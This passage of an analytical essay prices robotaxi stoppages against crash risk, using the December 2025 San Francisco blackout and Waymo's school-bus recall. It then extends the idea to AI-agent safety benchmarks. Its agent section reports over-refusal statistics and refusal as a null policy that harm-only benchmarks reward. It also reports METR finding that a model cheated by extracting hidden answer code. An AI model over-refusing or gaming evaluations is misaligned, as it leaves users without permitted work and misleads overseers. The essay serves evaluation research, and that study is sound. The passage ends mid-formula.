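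Other figures from the same quarterly reports are public. Platform Aeronaut, a website that compiles them, lists 1,257,187 Waymo trips and 8.4 million miles in California for December 2025. Its monthly table runs to June 2026 and includes passengers and waiting times, but not stoppages. Companies have withheld some values since January. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports* lists 7.1 collisions and 13.0 complaints per 100,000 trips for the last quarter of 2025.

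Outsiders can't calculate a stoppage rate for Waymo because its miles are public but its stoppages aren't. They can't calculate a crash rate from the federal crash files either, because those list crashes without the miles driven.

Complaints are a poor substitute for the missing figures. The complaint rate works out to about 490 complaints in three months across California, less than a third of the two-minute stops in part of San Francisco on 20 December alone.

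We also can't tell how unusual 1,593 was without the ordinary daily figures. The blackout multiplied such stops by about 16 if Waymo's cars normally have 100 in the area on a Saturday, but only about doubled them if the cars normally have 800. The city's incident reports rose sevenfold, but they depend on people noticing and calling.

The companies worry most that the public will misread the data. Waymo and the industry association told the commission that figures on routine driving could mislead people and obscure important safety information. The mistaken claim about 1,500 stalled robotaxis supports this concern, but it came from a single total with little context. If Waymo had also published the number of stops per car, how long the stops lasted and the total for a normal Saturday, the mistake would have been easier to avoid and correct.

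SFMTA wants the commission to reject confidentiality claims for stops on public roads and to decide in advance which kinds of data are public. It warns that ride-hailing companies have been litigating similar claims for more than a decade. The agency's case is strongest for data on where cars stopped and for how long, since anyone on the street could have recorded it. Waymo has a better case for withholding information that would reveal how it staffs remote assistance, though the city also needs some assurance about that staffing.

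Publishing only the fleet-level figures would not be enough, because they are monthly and a single bad day can be hard to see in them. For example, a fleet might make 30,000 stops of one minute each in a normal month. If a blackout added 1,500 stops of 20 minutes each, the median would still be one minute. The average would rise to 1.9 minutes, but it would also do so if every stop lasted almost twice as long. Only daily totals or individual reports would show the blackout.

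From January through March 2025, the commission told companies to report every stop of at least two minutes, whether or not the car needed help. From April, they had to report only stops that required assistance. Anyone who obtains the data could therefore see a drop between the two quarters that comes entirely from the rule change.

### Fixes, new rules and the next stall

Waymo has made two changes in response to the December blackout. An internal alert warns staff when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, so that they can respond sooner. Waymo can also mark part of a city as being without power, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of confirmations they request. At the March hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption and described more training for emergency-line staff and a system for prioritising problems.

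Reducing requests should shorten the queue, but whether it is safe depends on what the confirmations achieved. If assistants approved almost every request, the checks delayed the cars for little safety benefit. If they often told a car to wait because another driver was about to run the intersection, removing the check could cause crashes. Waymo has not published how often its assistants said no.

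The DMV's new rules address the slow phone line. Since July 2026, deployed robotaxi companies have had to certify that staff will answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, according to the California DMV. When officials declare an area off limits, the company has two minutes to tell its cars to leave or avoid it. If its cars stay in the area, the company may face permit restrictions or a suspension.

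These requirements would have covered the calls from Grant Avenue, where a dispatcher was still on hold 21 minutes after the city's first message. But the 30-second limit applies to calls from officials, not to requests from the cars, so a company could answer every dispatcher immediately and still leave hundreds of cars waiting for advice. A car told to leave may also be unable to, particularly if it needs help to cross the next intersection. The DMV does require companies to describe their response times for remote assistance in their safety case, so it can ask what would happen if many cars needed help at once.

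Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues that the current rulemaking needed to address. The city disagreed and asked for mandatory emergency plans scaled to the size of each fleet, with exercises to test them. The city has the better argument. Waymo's fixes deal with dark traffic lights, but an earthquake could also damage roads and cut the communications that remote assistance depends on. The risk also grows with the fleet, because the same fault can strand more cars and send more requests to the staff at once.

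An alert about dark traffic lights would not have prevented the jam after the fireworks on 4 July 2026. That jam involved dead batteries and a line of cars behind a disabled car.

That jam could also look quite different in the two sets of statistics. A car with a dead battery in a traffic lane needs someone to retrieve it, so it would count under both definitions. A car that queued behind it and later drove on with remote advice would be a stoppage event but not an immobilization. The DMV's first quarterly reports cover a period that includes 4 July, and companies state on the form whether several of their cars were immobilized within 50 metres of each other. These answers could help identify a mass stall, but only among cars that needed a human to move them.

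## Putting a price on a stopped vehicle

A robotaxi that waits at a dark traffic light for a remote assistant's answer, as many did in the December 2025 blackout, avoids a small risk of a crash but holds up everyone behind it. Whether waiting is the better choice depends on the size of the risk, the length of the wait, and how many minutes of blocked street are as bad as one crash.

### When waiting costs more than it saves

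Let p be the probability that proceeding now causes a crash, C the cost of that crash, and w the cost of waiting until the car can go safely. Proceeding is the better choice when

pC < w, which is the same as p < w / C.

A metric that counts only crashes sets w to zero. Waiting then scores better whenever p is above zero, even if the risk is one in a billion, so a car that strictly follows the metric adopts the null policy.

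The prices in this table are invented. A crash costs $200,000, and blocking the street costs $4 a minute.

| Expected wait | Cost of waiting | Proceed if the risk of a crash is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | $4 | 0.00002 (1 in 50,000) |
| 10 minutes | $40 | 0.0002 (1 in 5,000) |
| 30 minutes | $120 | 0.0006 (about 1 in 1,700) |

If the software estimates the risk at 1 in 10,000, proceeding has an expected cost of $20, the same as blocking traffic for five minutes. The car should therefore wait on an ordinary day, when an answer comes within a minute, but go when help takes 30 minutes, even though the estimated risk is the same.

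This assumes that waiting removes the risk. If a risk q remains after the assistant has answered, the car should proceed at once when (p − q)C < w. If the assistant catches only half the dangerous crossings, waiting is worth $10, or two and a half minutes. Time already spent waiting shouldn't affect the choice, because only the remaining wait can be avoided. The car rarely has an estimate of the remaining wait, but the company could send it one based on the length of the queue.

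Estimating p is harder. To show with 95 percent confidence that a type of crossing has a crash risk below 1 in 50,000, a company needs about 150,000 crossings without a crash. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, quotes Waymo's statement that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the blackout. Even if none of those crossings ended in a crash, they would only show that the risk is below about 1 in 2,300. At the invented prices, that justifies driving on only if the car would otherwise wait more than 21 minutes. Assistants had presumably approved some of the crossings, so the risk without approval could be higher.

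### Where real prices could come from

Governments already price travel time when they decide which roads to build. In its guidance, the US Department of Transportation values an hour of travel at a percentage of hourly income that depends on the trip's purpose, mode and distance. Caltrans, California's transport department, lists $21.80 an hour per person for local personal travel in a 2026 table and notes that federal guidance doubles the value of waiting time. At $21.80 an hour, the invented $4 a minute is the cost of delaying 11 people.

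For deaths, the US Department of Transportation uses a value of a statistical life of $14.2 million for 2025. This is the total that a group of people would pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying that together prevent one death on average. The invented $200,000 is 1.4 percent of that, so it would suit a type of crash that kills one person in about every 70 crashes and does no other damage.

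Medical studies can help price a delayed ambulance. Goto, Funada and Goto (2018), in *Relationship Between Emergency Medical Services Response Time and Bystander Intervention*, analysed 553,426 cardiac arrests outside hospital in Japan. Each extra minute of response time was associated with 11 percent lower odds of surviving a month without serious brain damage. For a patient with a 10 percent chance, a one-minute delay would lower it to 9.0 percent and a five-minute delay to 5.8 percent. At the federal value of a life, the first minute of delay costs about $142,000.

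*Influence of advanced life support response time on out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, a study of 4,278 cases in Taipei, similarly found that the chance of survival fell 7 percent for every minute of delay. Both studies compare patients who happened to wait for different lengths of time, so other differences between the patients may explain part of the result. The Taipei study also left out response times of 15 minutes or more, so its result can't be used to estimate the harm from the 40-minute ambulance delay during the blackout. Cardiac arrest is also an extreme case, and the same delay does much less harm to a patient with a broken wrist.

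Companies already pay fines for stopped vehicles, but the fines track harm poorly. Waymo's San Francisco parking tickets in 2024 cost it about $110 each, whether the car stood for two minutes or two hours. California's penalty for blocking first responders applies only after 30 minutes. A charge per minute, set higher when an emergency vehicle is waiting, would give companies a reason to clear the street sooner.

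A regulator can also limit the quantity of harm and let the company work out the price. For example, a RAND analysis describes a federal limit of 2,500 vehicles on exemptions from safety standards, which limits the public's exposure without anyone having to put a price on a crash. A permit could cap the minutes that a fleet blocks traffic each month. The company would then have to raise w in its software, or hire more assistants, until it stayed under the cap. However, a monthly cap would count a minute outside a fire station the same as a minute in a cul-de-sac.

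### Why the cost depends on place and on other stopped cars

A car that stops in a cul-de-sac at 3 a.m. may cost nobody anything, but Waymos delayed a Muni vehicle for 41 minutes during the blackout. If 40 people were aboard, a hypothetical number, they together lost about $600 worth of time at $21.80 an hour each.

The chance of delaying an ambulance varies even more. If a car stopped on an ordinary street has a 1 in 100,000 chance, in any minute, of delaying an ambulance to a cardiac arrest by that minute, the risk adds $1.42 to the cost of each minute. Outside a hospital entrance, where the chance might be 1 in 1,000, it adds $142. These probabilities are also invented, but they show why one citywide price would be far too low in some places and too high in others.

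When several cars stop at once, the total delay can also exceed the sum of the delays each would cause alone. If one of two parallel streets is blocked, 100 drivers might each lose two minutes by taking the other. If both are blocked, 200 drivers might each lose 15 minutes. The first stop causes 200 minutes of delay and the second adds 2,800, although the two cars did the same thing. Smith suggests that when robotaxis block each other, clearing the jam may mean freeing particular cars first. This is hard for a system that treats each car as independent.

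The queue for remote assistance creates a less visible cost. In the earlier example, staff answer 20 requests a minute and need two hours to work through an hour-long surge. A car that requests help at the start gets an answer almost immediately, but it delays each of the roughly 2,400 requests that follow by three seconds. Together, those cars wait about two more hours, which costs $480 if each is blocking a street at $4 a minute. A car programmed to account only for its own wait will therefore request help too often during a surge.

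### Objections to putting a price on it

An average can hide rare but terrible outcomes. If 98 of 100 crashes cost $5,000 each and two kill someone, the average is about $289,000, which is far from the cost of any of them. C should instead be the cost of the crash that is likely in the situation at hand. If a shape on the road might be a person, C should be close to the value of a life, and a one-minute wait at $4 is then worthwhile unless the risk is below about 1 in 3.5 million. An average can also hide grave harm from waiting, because most stops cause only minor delay, and an average based on those would leave out the rare stop that holds up an ambulance.

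A price also doesn't determine who bears the harm. A bus passenger stuck behind a robotaxi never chose the ride and gets nothing if the company pays the city a fine. First responders also bear some of the harm when they have to move the cars, and Smith describes them as "effectively subsidizing" automated driving. This is a good reason for public bodies to set the prices and to report the harm to riders, other road users and emergency services separately. But w shouldn't be left at zero, because that would ignore the passenger's lost time. Pedestrians didn't choose the ride either, so someone who never agreed to the risk can be hurt whether the car stops or keeps going.

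Many people think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. The common law partly reflects this distinction, since a bystander usually has no duty to rescue a stranger. On this view, a company has a responsibility to a cyclist its car hits that it does not have to a patient whose ambulance is late because the car stopped in its way.

A stopped robotaxi that blocks an ambulance does more than allow harm, because it is itself the obstacle and the company put it there. Even if the software's failure to move is an omission, sending out a car that can get stuck is an act. A robotaxi that drove past an injured person without calling for help would merely be allowing harm, because the person would have been no better off without the car. This difference matters in law, where someone who creates a danger often has a duty to deal with it, and drivers can be fined for obstructing traffic even though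 all they did was stand still.

Those who still think that hitting someone is worse can count harm by acting k times as much, in which case the car should proceed when kpC < w. With k = 10, a crash risk of 1 in 10,000 justifies a wait of up to 50 minutes instead of five. Only an infinite k would justify every wait, and few people who value the distinction would choose one.

Some rules should hold however much the delay costs. A driver stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights shouldn't calculate whether the children have probably finished crossing. The delay is usually short, the possible harm is the death of a child, and nobody can reliably tell a risk of one in a million from one in ten thousand by looking at the bus. A fixed rule protects against errors in these estimates. Prices can still be used for choices the rule leaves open.

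Deciding which rules to treat as absolute is difficult. A car that treated every traffic law that way would get stuck behind a stopped delivery truck if passing it meant crossing a double yellow line.

### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo has decided that its cars may cross the line in that case. *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025) reports that Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told the Wall Street Journal that the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. In effect, Waymo was giving more weight than before to the disruption a stopped car causes.

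One regular passenger told Bindley that she used to avoid taking Waymos downtown after one got stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car. She now thinks they manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes pass very close to other cars. A pedestrian was unhappy that a Waymo started accelerating as soon as he had cleared its front. At a four-way stop, another Waymo went at the same time as the car beside it instead of waiting its turn. In September 2025, police in San Bruno saw a Waymo make an illegal U-turn but could not cite it.

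These anecdotes have the same weakness as San Francisco's early complaints about stopped cars. They show that the driving changed, which Waymo confirms, but not how often the cars now break rules or how much less they block traffic. The crash data show no sign that the change made injuries more common, since Waymo's injury-crash rate from April to June 2026 was below its earlier average. But a more assertive car could frighten pedestrians or force others to brake without raising that rate.

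### The school-bus recall

While the cars were becoming more assertive, some of them passed stopped school buses. Waymo described the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software already had a feature to keep the cars from impeding priority vehicles, such as public buses and school buses. A release that began on 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car stopped for a school bus was blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

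The feature reasonably counted obstruction as a harm, since a robotaxi that holds up a bus can delay dozens of people. But the software wrongly classified the car as an obstruction, and no rule gave staying stopped priority over getting out of the way. The remedy added that rule, so the car no longer prioritizes moving when it should stay stopped for a school bus.

Waymo's account doesn't mention the effort to make its cars more assertive. That effort and what the account describes both involve a reluctance to block traffic, and they overlapped in time, but no public evidence shows that one caused the other.

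The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which had the defect. Waymo knew of 12 citations linked to the defect and no collisions. The first known case was on 22 September, and all the cars had the update by 17 November, eight weeks later. In Austin, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The Austin school district documented 19 violations that autumn and asked Waymo to stop operating when the district's school buses were running, but Waymo refused.

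The violations continued after the update. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus. The NTSB, the federal accident investigator, says in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) that the car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

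This failure differed from the one that had prompted Waymo's recall. The car was appropriately cautious in waiting and requesting help, but it then passed the bus because the answer it received was wrong. Five human drivers also passed the bus that morning.

Waymo claims that its cars are better than human drivers around school buses. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* quotes Waymo's safety chief, who pointed out that human drivers in the Austin district had illegally passed school buses more than 10,000 times a year. Waymo's cars had done so there at least 24 times by late January, about halfway through the school year. That is roughly half a percent of the violations human drivers would have committed in that time at the old rate. Waymo's cars were safer only if they made up more than half a percent of the vehicles that met a stopped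 school bus, and no published figure shows whether they did.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a query into whether the recall had worked, because most of the reported incidents came after the update. Waymo replied that it has improved the cars' behaviour and has had no citations since March, according to The Straits Times.

### Waiting as a national policy

Regulators deciding whether to allow automated driving must choose between going ahead and waiting, as an automated car must when it detects a possible hazard. If they wait, automated cars kill nobody, but human drivers continue to kill people. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND estimated how many deaths such a delay might cause. They compared allowing consumers to use automated cars once the cars were 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they were 75 or 90 percent safer.

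The comparison uses a simple model, which Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, describe separately. The user chooses when automated cars arrive, how quickly they spread, how safe they are at first and later, and whether older cars can be upgraded. The user also chooses how much people drive and how the safety of ordinary cars changes. The model then calculates the deaths in each year with and without automated cars. If the total amount of driving stays the same, the lives saved in a year are roughly

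D × s × e,

where D is the number of deaths without automated cars, s their share of all miles, and e their safety advantage. With 37,000 deaths a year, about the number in 2016, cars that are 10 percent safer and drive 10 percent of the miles save 370 lives. If they are 90 percent safer and drive 80 percent of the miles, they save about 26,600. The case for early release therefore depends mainly on whether it makes s and e grow sooner, and much less on the lives saved in the first years.

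In one pair of scenarios from RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017), autonomous cars that are 10 percent safer than human drivers go on sale in 2020, become about 90 percent safer by 2035, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. If nearly perfect cars arrive in 2040 instead, they save 580,000 lives by 2070, even though drivers adopt them faster. Across 500 scenarios, waiting never reduced deaths in the long term, though in a few it did in the short term.

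That result is less general than it sounds, because the scenarios are combinations of assumptions, and having many of them doesn't make any one likely. *Rand's AV Study* (2017), a personal blog, objected that the future has too many unknown variables to model. Kalra and Groves acknowledge that their model doesn't predict how quickly the cars will spread or improve. The model is still useful for showing which assumptions would make waiting worthwhile.

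Kalra and Groves found in 2017 that waiting could be about as good as early release if the cars improved rapidly without widespread deployment, which they thought unlikely. Such improvement now looks more plausible. Waymo has reached an injury-crash rate far below the human benchmark after driving less than a hundredth of one percent of the miles that Americans drive in a year, though its record in a few cities doesn't show that a car sold to consumers for use anywhere could improve as quickly. Waymo started small and expanded as evidence accumulated, rather than waiting for near perfection or releasing its cars everywhere. The comparison in *The Enemy of Good* leaves out this policy.

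Regulators would also struggle to know when a car had become 10 percent safer. Kalra and Paddock's earlier estimates, scaled up, imply that it would take roughly 50 billion miles to show a 10 percent reduction in deaths. RAND concedes that there was no accepted way to tell when a car had reached a chosen threshold. A company could sincerely believe its cars were 10 percent safer when they were 10 percent more dangerous.

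In Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*, Kalra compares early automated cars with new human drivers, whom society lets onto the road so that they can learn. The comparison is limited because a teenager's bad habit affects one car, whereas Waymo's school-bus defect was in all 3,067 of its cars. However, Waymo could correct the whole fleet within weeks, which isn't possible with teenage drivers.

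A bad crash could also set the technology back. Groves told Transport Topics that if the public was unprepared for deaths, the technology might be "put on ice for 20 years". Cruise lost its driverless permits after one crash, but the rest of the industry carried on. Kalra thought the best policy was probably between the two she had compared. During the research, her husband was president of Nuro, which develops automated driving. RAND disclosed this, said he had no influence on the report, and had the report peer reviewed.

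The estimates also leave out harm from stopped cars. The model can count injuries or crashes instead of deaths, but it has no input for ambulances that arrive late because a robotaxi blocked them. This hardly matters when only a few robotaxis are on the road. If automated cars drove 80 percent of all miles, however, one fault could stop a large part of a city's traffic at once, and crash reports would not include some of the resulting deaths.

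## Inaction in the safety metrics of AI agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model uses software tools to do tasks for a person, such as searching a company's files, sending an email or changing a database. Developers test agents on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. An agent that follows the null policy of refusing every task deletes no files and leaks no secrets, so it gets a perfect score on any benchmark that counts only harmful actions. According to *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026), 60 percent of the benchmarks in its core set measure only unsafe behaviour, so they can't be used to distinguish a safe model from one that refuses everything.

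### What replaces miles and disengagements

An agent's exposure is the work during which it could have done harm. Evaluators can count it in tasks, steps or hours, and the choice can change which of two agents looks safer. Suppose one agent does harm 10 times in 1,000 tasks of 5 steps each, and another does harm 5 times in 100 tasks of 100 steps each. The second agent's rate of harm is five times the first's per task (5 percent against 1 percent), but only a quarter of the first's per step (0.5 against 2 per 1,000 steps).

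Safety rates for agents are usually best measured per task, because people want tasks done. An agent can lower its rate per step by adding harmless steps, such as rereading a file, just as easy miles lower a vehicle's rate per mile. A rate per hour makes a slow agent look safer. But a rate per task means little unless the tasks are of similar length. *BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in long conversations with simulated users, some of them hostile. OpenAI's older model GPT-4o acted unsafely in 5 percent of runs that ended after one turn, but in 22 percent of full-length runs.

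An AI agent's closest equivalent to a disengagement is an escalation, in which the agent stops and hands a question or the whole task to a person. A person can also interrupt the agent, just as a safety driver can take the wheel. If a metric counts every escalation against the agent, developers have an incentive to make the agent continue when it should ask. California's disengagement reports created the same incentive. A metric that ignores escalations lets an agent score well by asking about everything.

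In place of a blocked lane, there is work that the agent leaves undone or half done.

### Where the analogy fails

Declining a task often changes nothing. If an AI agent won't rename a folder of photos, the user can do it by hand and nobody else is affected. A stopped car blocks the road and delays strangers, so an agent that never starts a task usually does less harm than a car that stops in traffic.

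An agent stopping halfway through a task is much closer to a car stopping in traffic. Suppose an agent is moving 10,000 customer records to a new database and stops after 6,000. Staff may not know which database to trust, and some customers may get two bills or none. A metric should therefore record the state in which the agent left things, including whether it undid its unfinished changes.

Declining can also do harm when somebody relies on the agent to keep working. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude's developer, Anthropic, lists agents that monitor email and alert staff to urgent messages. If such an agent silently stops, an urgent message may go unread because staff assume the agent is still monitoring the inbox. This kind of omission harm can occur even though the agent blocks nothing.

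Refusal also works differently for actions than for text. When a chatbot refuses to write something harmful, the refusal prevents the harm. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) points out that refusing an action can strand the user, and that the safe course is usually to do the task within limits. For example, an agent cleaning up a shared drive can delete the temporary files and leave the contracts alone. A score that records only "refused" or "complied" would count this the same as deleting everything.

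An agent waiting for an answer has more options than a waiting car. It can work on another part of the task or look for the missing information itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) describes a model in which an agent keeps searching after it asks a question and withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. But several agents may depend on one person for answers, so their questions can pile up, as the robotaxis' requests did during the December 2025 blackout.

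### How often agents stop to ask

The best public field data come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. Anthropic divided its use into turns, each lasting from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. People who had used it for around 10 sessions interrupted Claude in 5 percent of turns, and experienced users did so in about 9 percent.

Experienced users more often let Claude work without approving each action, and stepped in when something went wrong. New users approved actions one at a time and had less need to interrupt. The higher interruption rate among experienced users therefore doesn't mean that they had a worse agent. If a regulator ranked agents by interruptions, the ranking would partly measure how people supervise them, much as disengagement rates depended on safety drivers.

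Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Most of its stops had little to do with preventing harm. Claude offered a choice between approaches in 35 percent of them, needed a password or other access in 12 percent, and asked for approval before acting in only 11 percent. A count of stops alone would not distinguish a question about which layout the user prefers from a request for permission to delete something.

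People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent of interruptions). Another 17 percent of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Because this category combines inaction with excessive action, it can't be used to measure either.

Anthropic acknowledges that these data don't show whether Claude stopped at the right moments. Claude classified the reasons itself, and the sessions come from one company's product. Among Anthropic's own staff, human interventions fell from an average of 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025. Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled over the same period, so better performance is a more likely explanation for the drop than people having stopped checking.

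An escalation prevents harm only if the person makes the right decision. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of requests for permission to run a command but reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude presents. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many users click without reading. However, the company was arguing for a feature that replaces those requests, and a 97 percent approval rate would be correct if 97 percent of the commands were safe. A benchmark that counts every escalation as a safe outcome assumes that the person always decides correctly, but the remote assistant who told a Waymo that no school bus was signalling was wrong.

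*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests whether agents ask when they need to. With complete information, agents passed 75 to 89 percent of the tasks. When the benchmark withheld some of it and left them to decide whether to ask, they passed 4 to 24 percent. The benchmark scores their questions with Ask-F1, which combines precision P, the share of questions that were needed, with recall R, the share of missing facts the agent asked about. The standard F1 formula is

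F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose 20 facts are missing from a set of tasks. An agent that asks 100 questions and finds all 20 has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.2, so its F1 score is 0.33. An agent that asks 15 questions, 12 of them useful, has a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 0.6, so it scores 0.69. An agent therefore scores poorly if it asks about everything, and zero if it never asks. But F1 gives every missing fact the same weight, whether it is a preferred font or permission to delete an account.

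### Benchmarks that measure harm and completion

Some new benchmarks record whether an agent finished the task but leave completion out of the main score. *BARC-Bench* (Li, Luu et al., 2026) gives agents 110 legitimate office requests in nine simulated workplaces. In one request, a manager wants to book a meeting about an employee's poor performance, and the agent has to keep the reason off the company-wide calendar. Each attempt ends in a safe completion, a deferral (the agent asks the user instead of finishing) or an unsafe action.

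Each model attempted every task five times, and a task counted as safe only if all five attempts avoided an unsafe action. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was safe on 72.7 percent of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 on 37.3 percent. Deferrals counted as safe, so an agent that answered every request with a question would have scored 100 percent. Li and colleagues chose this scoring because they mainly wanted to know how often models do harm, and they acknowledge that it doesn't fully describe a system that is both safe and useful. The results are good evidence that Astra acted unsafely on fewer of these tasks, but they don't show how many it finished. They also don't show how often either model would act unsafely in ordinary office work, because the benchmark kept only tasks that another OpenAI model had repeatedly failed.

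Yang, Mi and colleagues (2026), in *AgentBoundary*, measured both sides. They started with 1,000 harmful tasks and built three variants of each, using the same tools and a similar sequence of steps. One variant was plainly harmless, one looked risky but was authorised, and one looked routine but was not authorised. An approved mass deletion of old accounts, for example, would look risky but be authorised. The agent should complete the authorised tasks and block the unauthorised ones. These are four of the 17 systems they tested:

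| Model | Routine-looking, unauthorised: handled safely | Risky-looking, authorised: completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99.9% | 40.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.5% | 28.7% |
| Kimi K3 | 99.5% | 58.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 66.4% | 90.2% |

A benchmark that measured only harm would give GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 the same score, although Kimi completed twice as many of the authorised tasks. The matched variants also help to distinguish caution from incompetence, because a model that can do the harmless version of a task but not the risky-looking one probably misjudged the risk.

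The choice between Opus and Kimi depends on how much worse an unsafe action is than an undone task. Over 1,000 authorised and 1,000 unauthorised tasks, Opus would leave 183 more authorised tasks undone than Kimi and take four fewer unsafe actions. Opus is therefore the better choice only if one unsafe action is worse than about 46 undone tasks. If unauthorised tasks were a hundredth as common as authorised ones, that threshold would rise to about 4,600, so the mix of tasks an agent is given in real use matters as much as its scores. The difference between one unsafe action and five could also be due to chance.

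More caution does not always make an agent safer. Yang and colleagues trained an add-on that revises an agent's reasoning just before the agent acts. Across ten systems, it raised the completion rate for authorised tasks that looked risky by an average of 18.2 percentage points, and the rate of safe handling of unauthorised tasks by 5.4 points.

*BLINDSPOT* also tests both permitted and prohibited tasks. It sorts each run into one of five outcomes: safe completion, correct refusal, unsafe completion, over-refusal (refusing something permitted) and indeterminate. Asif and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.6 had a lower unsafe-completion rate than Meta's Llama-3.3-70B (4 percent against 7 percent) but completed fewer benign tasks (72 percent against 97 percent). Mistral Large 3 did badly on both harm and usefulness, with 58 percent unsafe completions and 33 percent over-refusals.

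Llama's over-refusal rate was 10 percent and its completion rate was 97 percent, which add up to more than 100 percent. A run can have only one outcome, so the two percentages can't be shares of the same set of runs.

A simpler joint measure counts only tasks that the agent completes without breaking a rule. Levy, Wiesel and colleagues (2024) named this Completion under Policy in *ST-WebAgentBench*. They tested three web-browsing agents built on GPT-4o, now an old model. On average, the agents completed 24.3 percent of tasks, but only 15.0 percent without a violation.

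WebVoyager, the weakest of the three, had the smallest gap, at 12.8 percent against 10.3 percent. Levy and colleagues attribute this to WebVoyager seldom getting far enough into a task for the rules to apply, not to safer behaviour. Its low number of violations partly reflects low exposure, just as a car driven on empty roads may have few crashes.

Under this measure the null policy scores zero, as it should. But a task the agent declined and a task it completed by leaking customer data both score zero too, so the measure penalizes harm no more than inaction.

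### Runs left out of the score

A score also depends on which runs the evaluator leaves out. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long a skilled person would need. When it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026, the model often cheated. On one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) calculated the time horizon in three ways:

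| Treatment of runs with cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR considers none of these a robust measurement. Discarding the runs left no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

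Discarding attempts in which a model cheated can inflate its success rate. In an invented example, a model makes 100 attempts. It succeeds without cheating in 40, fails without cheating in 30 and cheats in the other 30. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 57 percent if the evaluator discards those attempts and 70 percent if cheating counts as success. The 57 percent figure assumes that without cheating, the model would have succeeded as often on those 30 attempts as on the rest, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

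The same problem arises with escalations. Suppose an agent completes 50 of 100 tasks, causes harm in 10 and escalates 40. If the evaluator drops the escalated tasks, the completion rate rises from 50 to 83 percent, and the harm rate rises from 10 to 17 percent. An evaluator who drops them only when calculating completion could report 83 percent completion and 10 percent harm, the more favorable figure for each rate. Evaluators should calculate both rates from the same set of tasks and list every excluded run.

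### Three agents and a price for harm

Consider three invented agents that each receive 1,000 tasks. An undone task costs 1, an escalation costs 0.2 because it takes some of a person's time, and a harm costs h. The total loss is

L = U + 0.2E + hH,

where U is the number of tasks left undone, E the number of escalations and H the number of tasks in which the agent does harm. With h = 20, the losses are:

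| Agent | Completed | Escalated | Harm | Undone | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| B | 600 | 390 | 10 | 0 | 278 |
| C | 900 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 812 |

A ranks first by count of harms because it does nothing. C ranks first on Completion under Policy, with 90 percent to B's 60 percent. B ranks first on the priced loss.

The ranking depends on h, the number of undone tasks that counts as much as one harm. B and C are equal when 78 + 10h = 12 + 40h, so h = 2.2. B and A are equal when 78 + 10h = 1,000, so h = 92.2. C is therefore the best of the three when h is below 2.2, B is best between 2.2 and 92.2, and A, the null policy, is best above 92.2. Doing nothing can be the right choice if harm is bad enough, for example if each mistake might delete a hospital's records. A robotaxi faces the same trade-off when it decides whether to wait or proceed.

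The ranking also depends on the penalty for each escalation. At 0.2, an agent that passed all 1,000 tasks to a person would have a total penalty of only 200 and beat B. If people could handle every task with so little effort, nobody would need the agent. A penalty of 0.2 makes sense for an occasional question to somebody with time to answer, but it should be higher if questions queue up or the person has to do the whole task. Above about 0.33 per escalation, B beats the agent that escalates everything.

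### Why the components should be public

Publishing only B's loss of 278 hides how many tasks were completed, undone, escalated or harmful. An agent that did no harm and left 278 tasks undone would have the same loss. A hospital might prefer that agent, while a shop tagging product photos might prefer B. If the evaluator publishes all four counts, readers can weight them for themselves.

A combined score always contains a price, even when the formula makes it hard to see. *Trust No Tool* (2026) scores agents on whether they block malicious tool calls and accept normal ones. If M is the percentage of malicious calls accepted and N the percentage of normal calls rejected, the formula simplifies to

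score = 100 − (ρ + 0.5)M − 1.5N,

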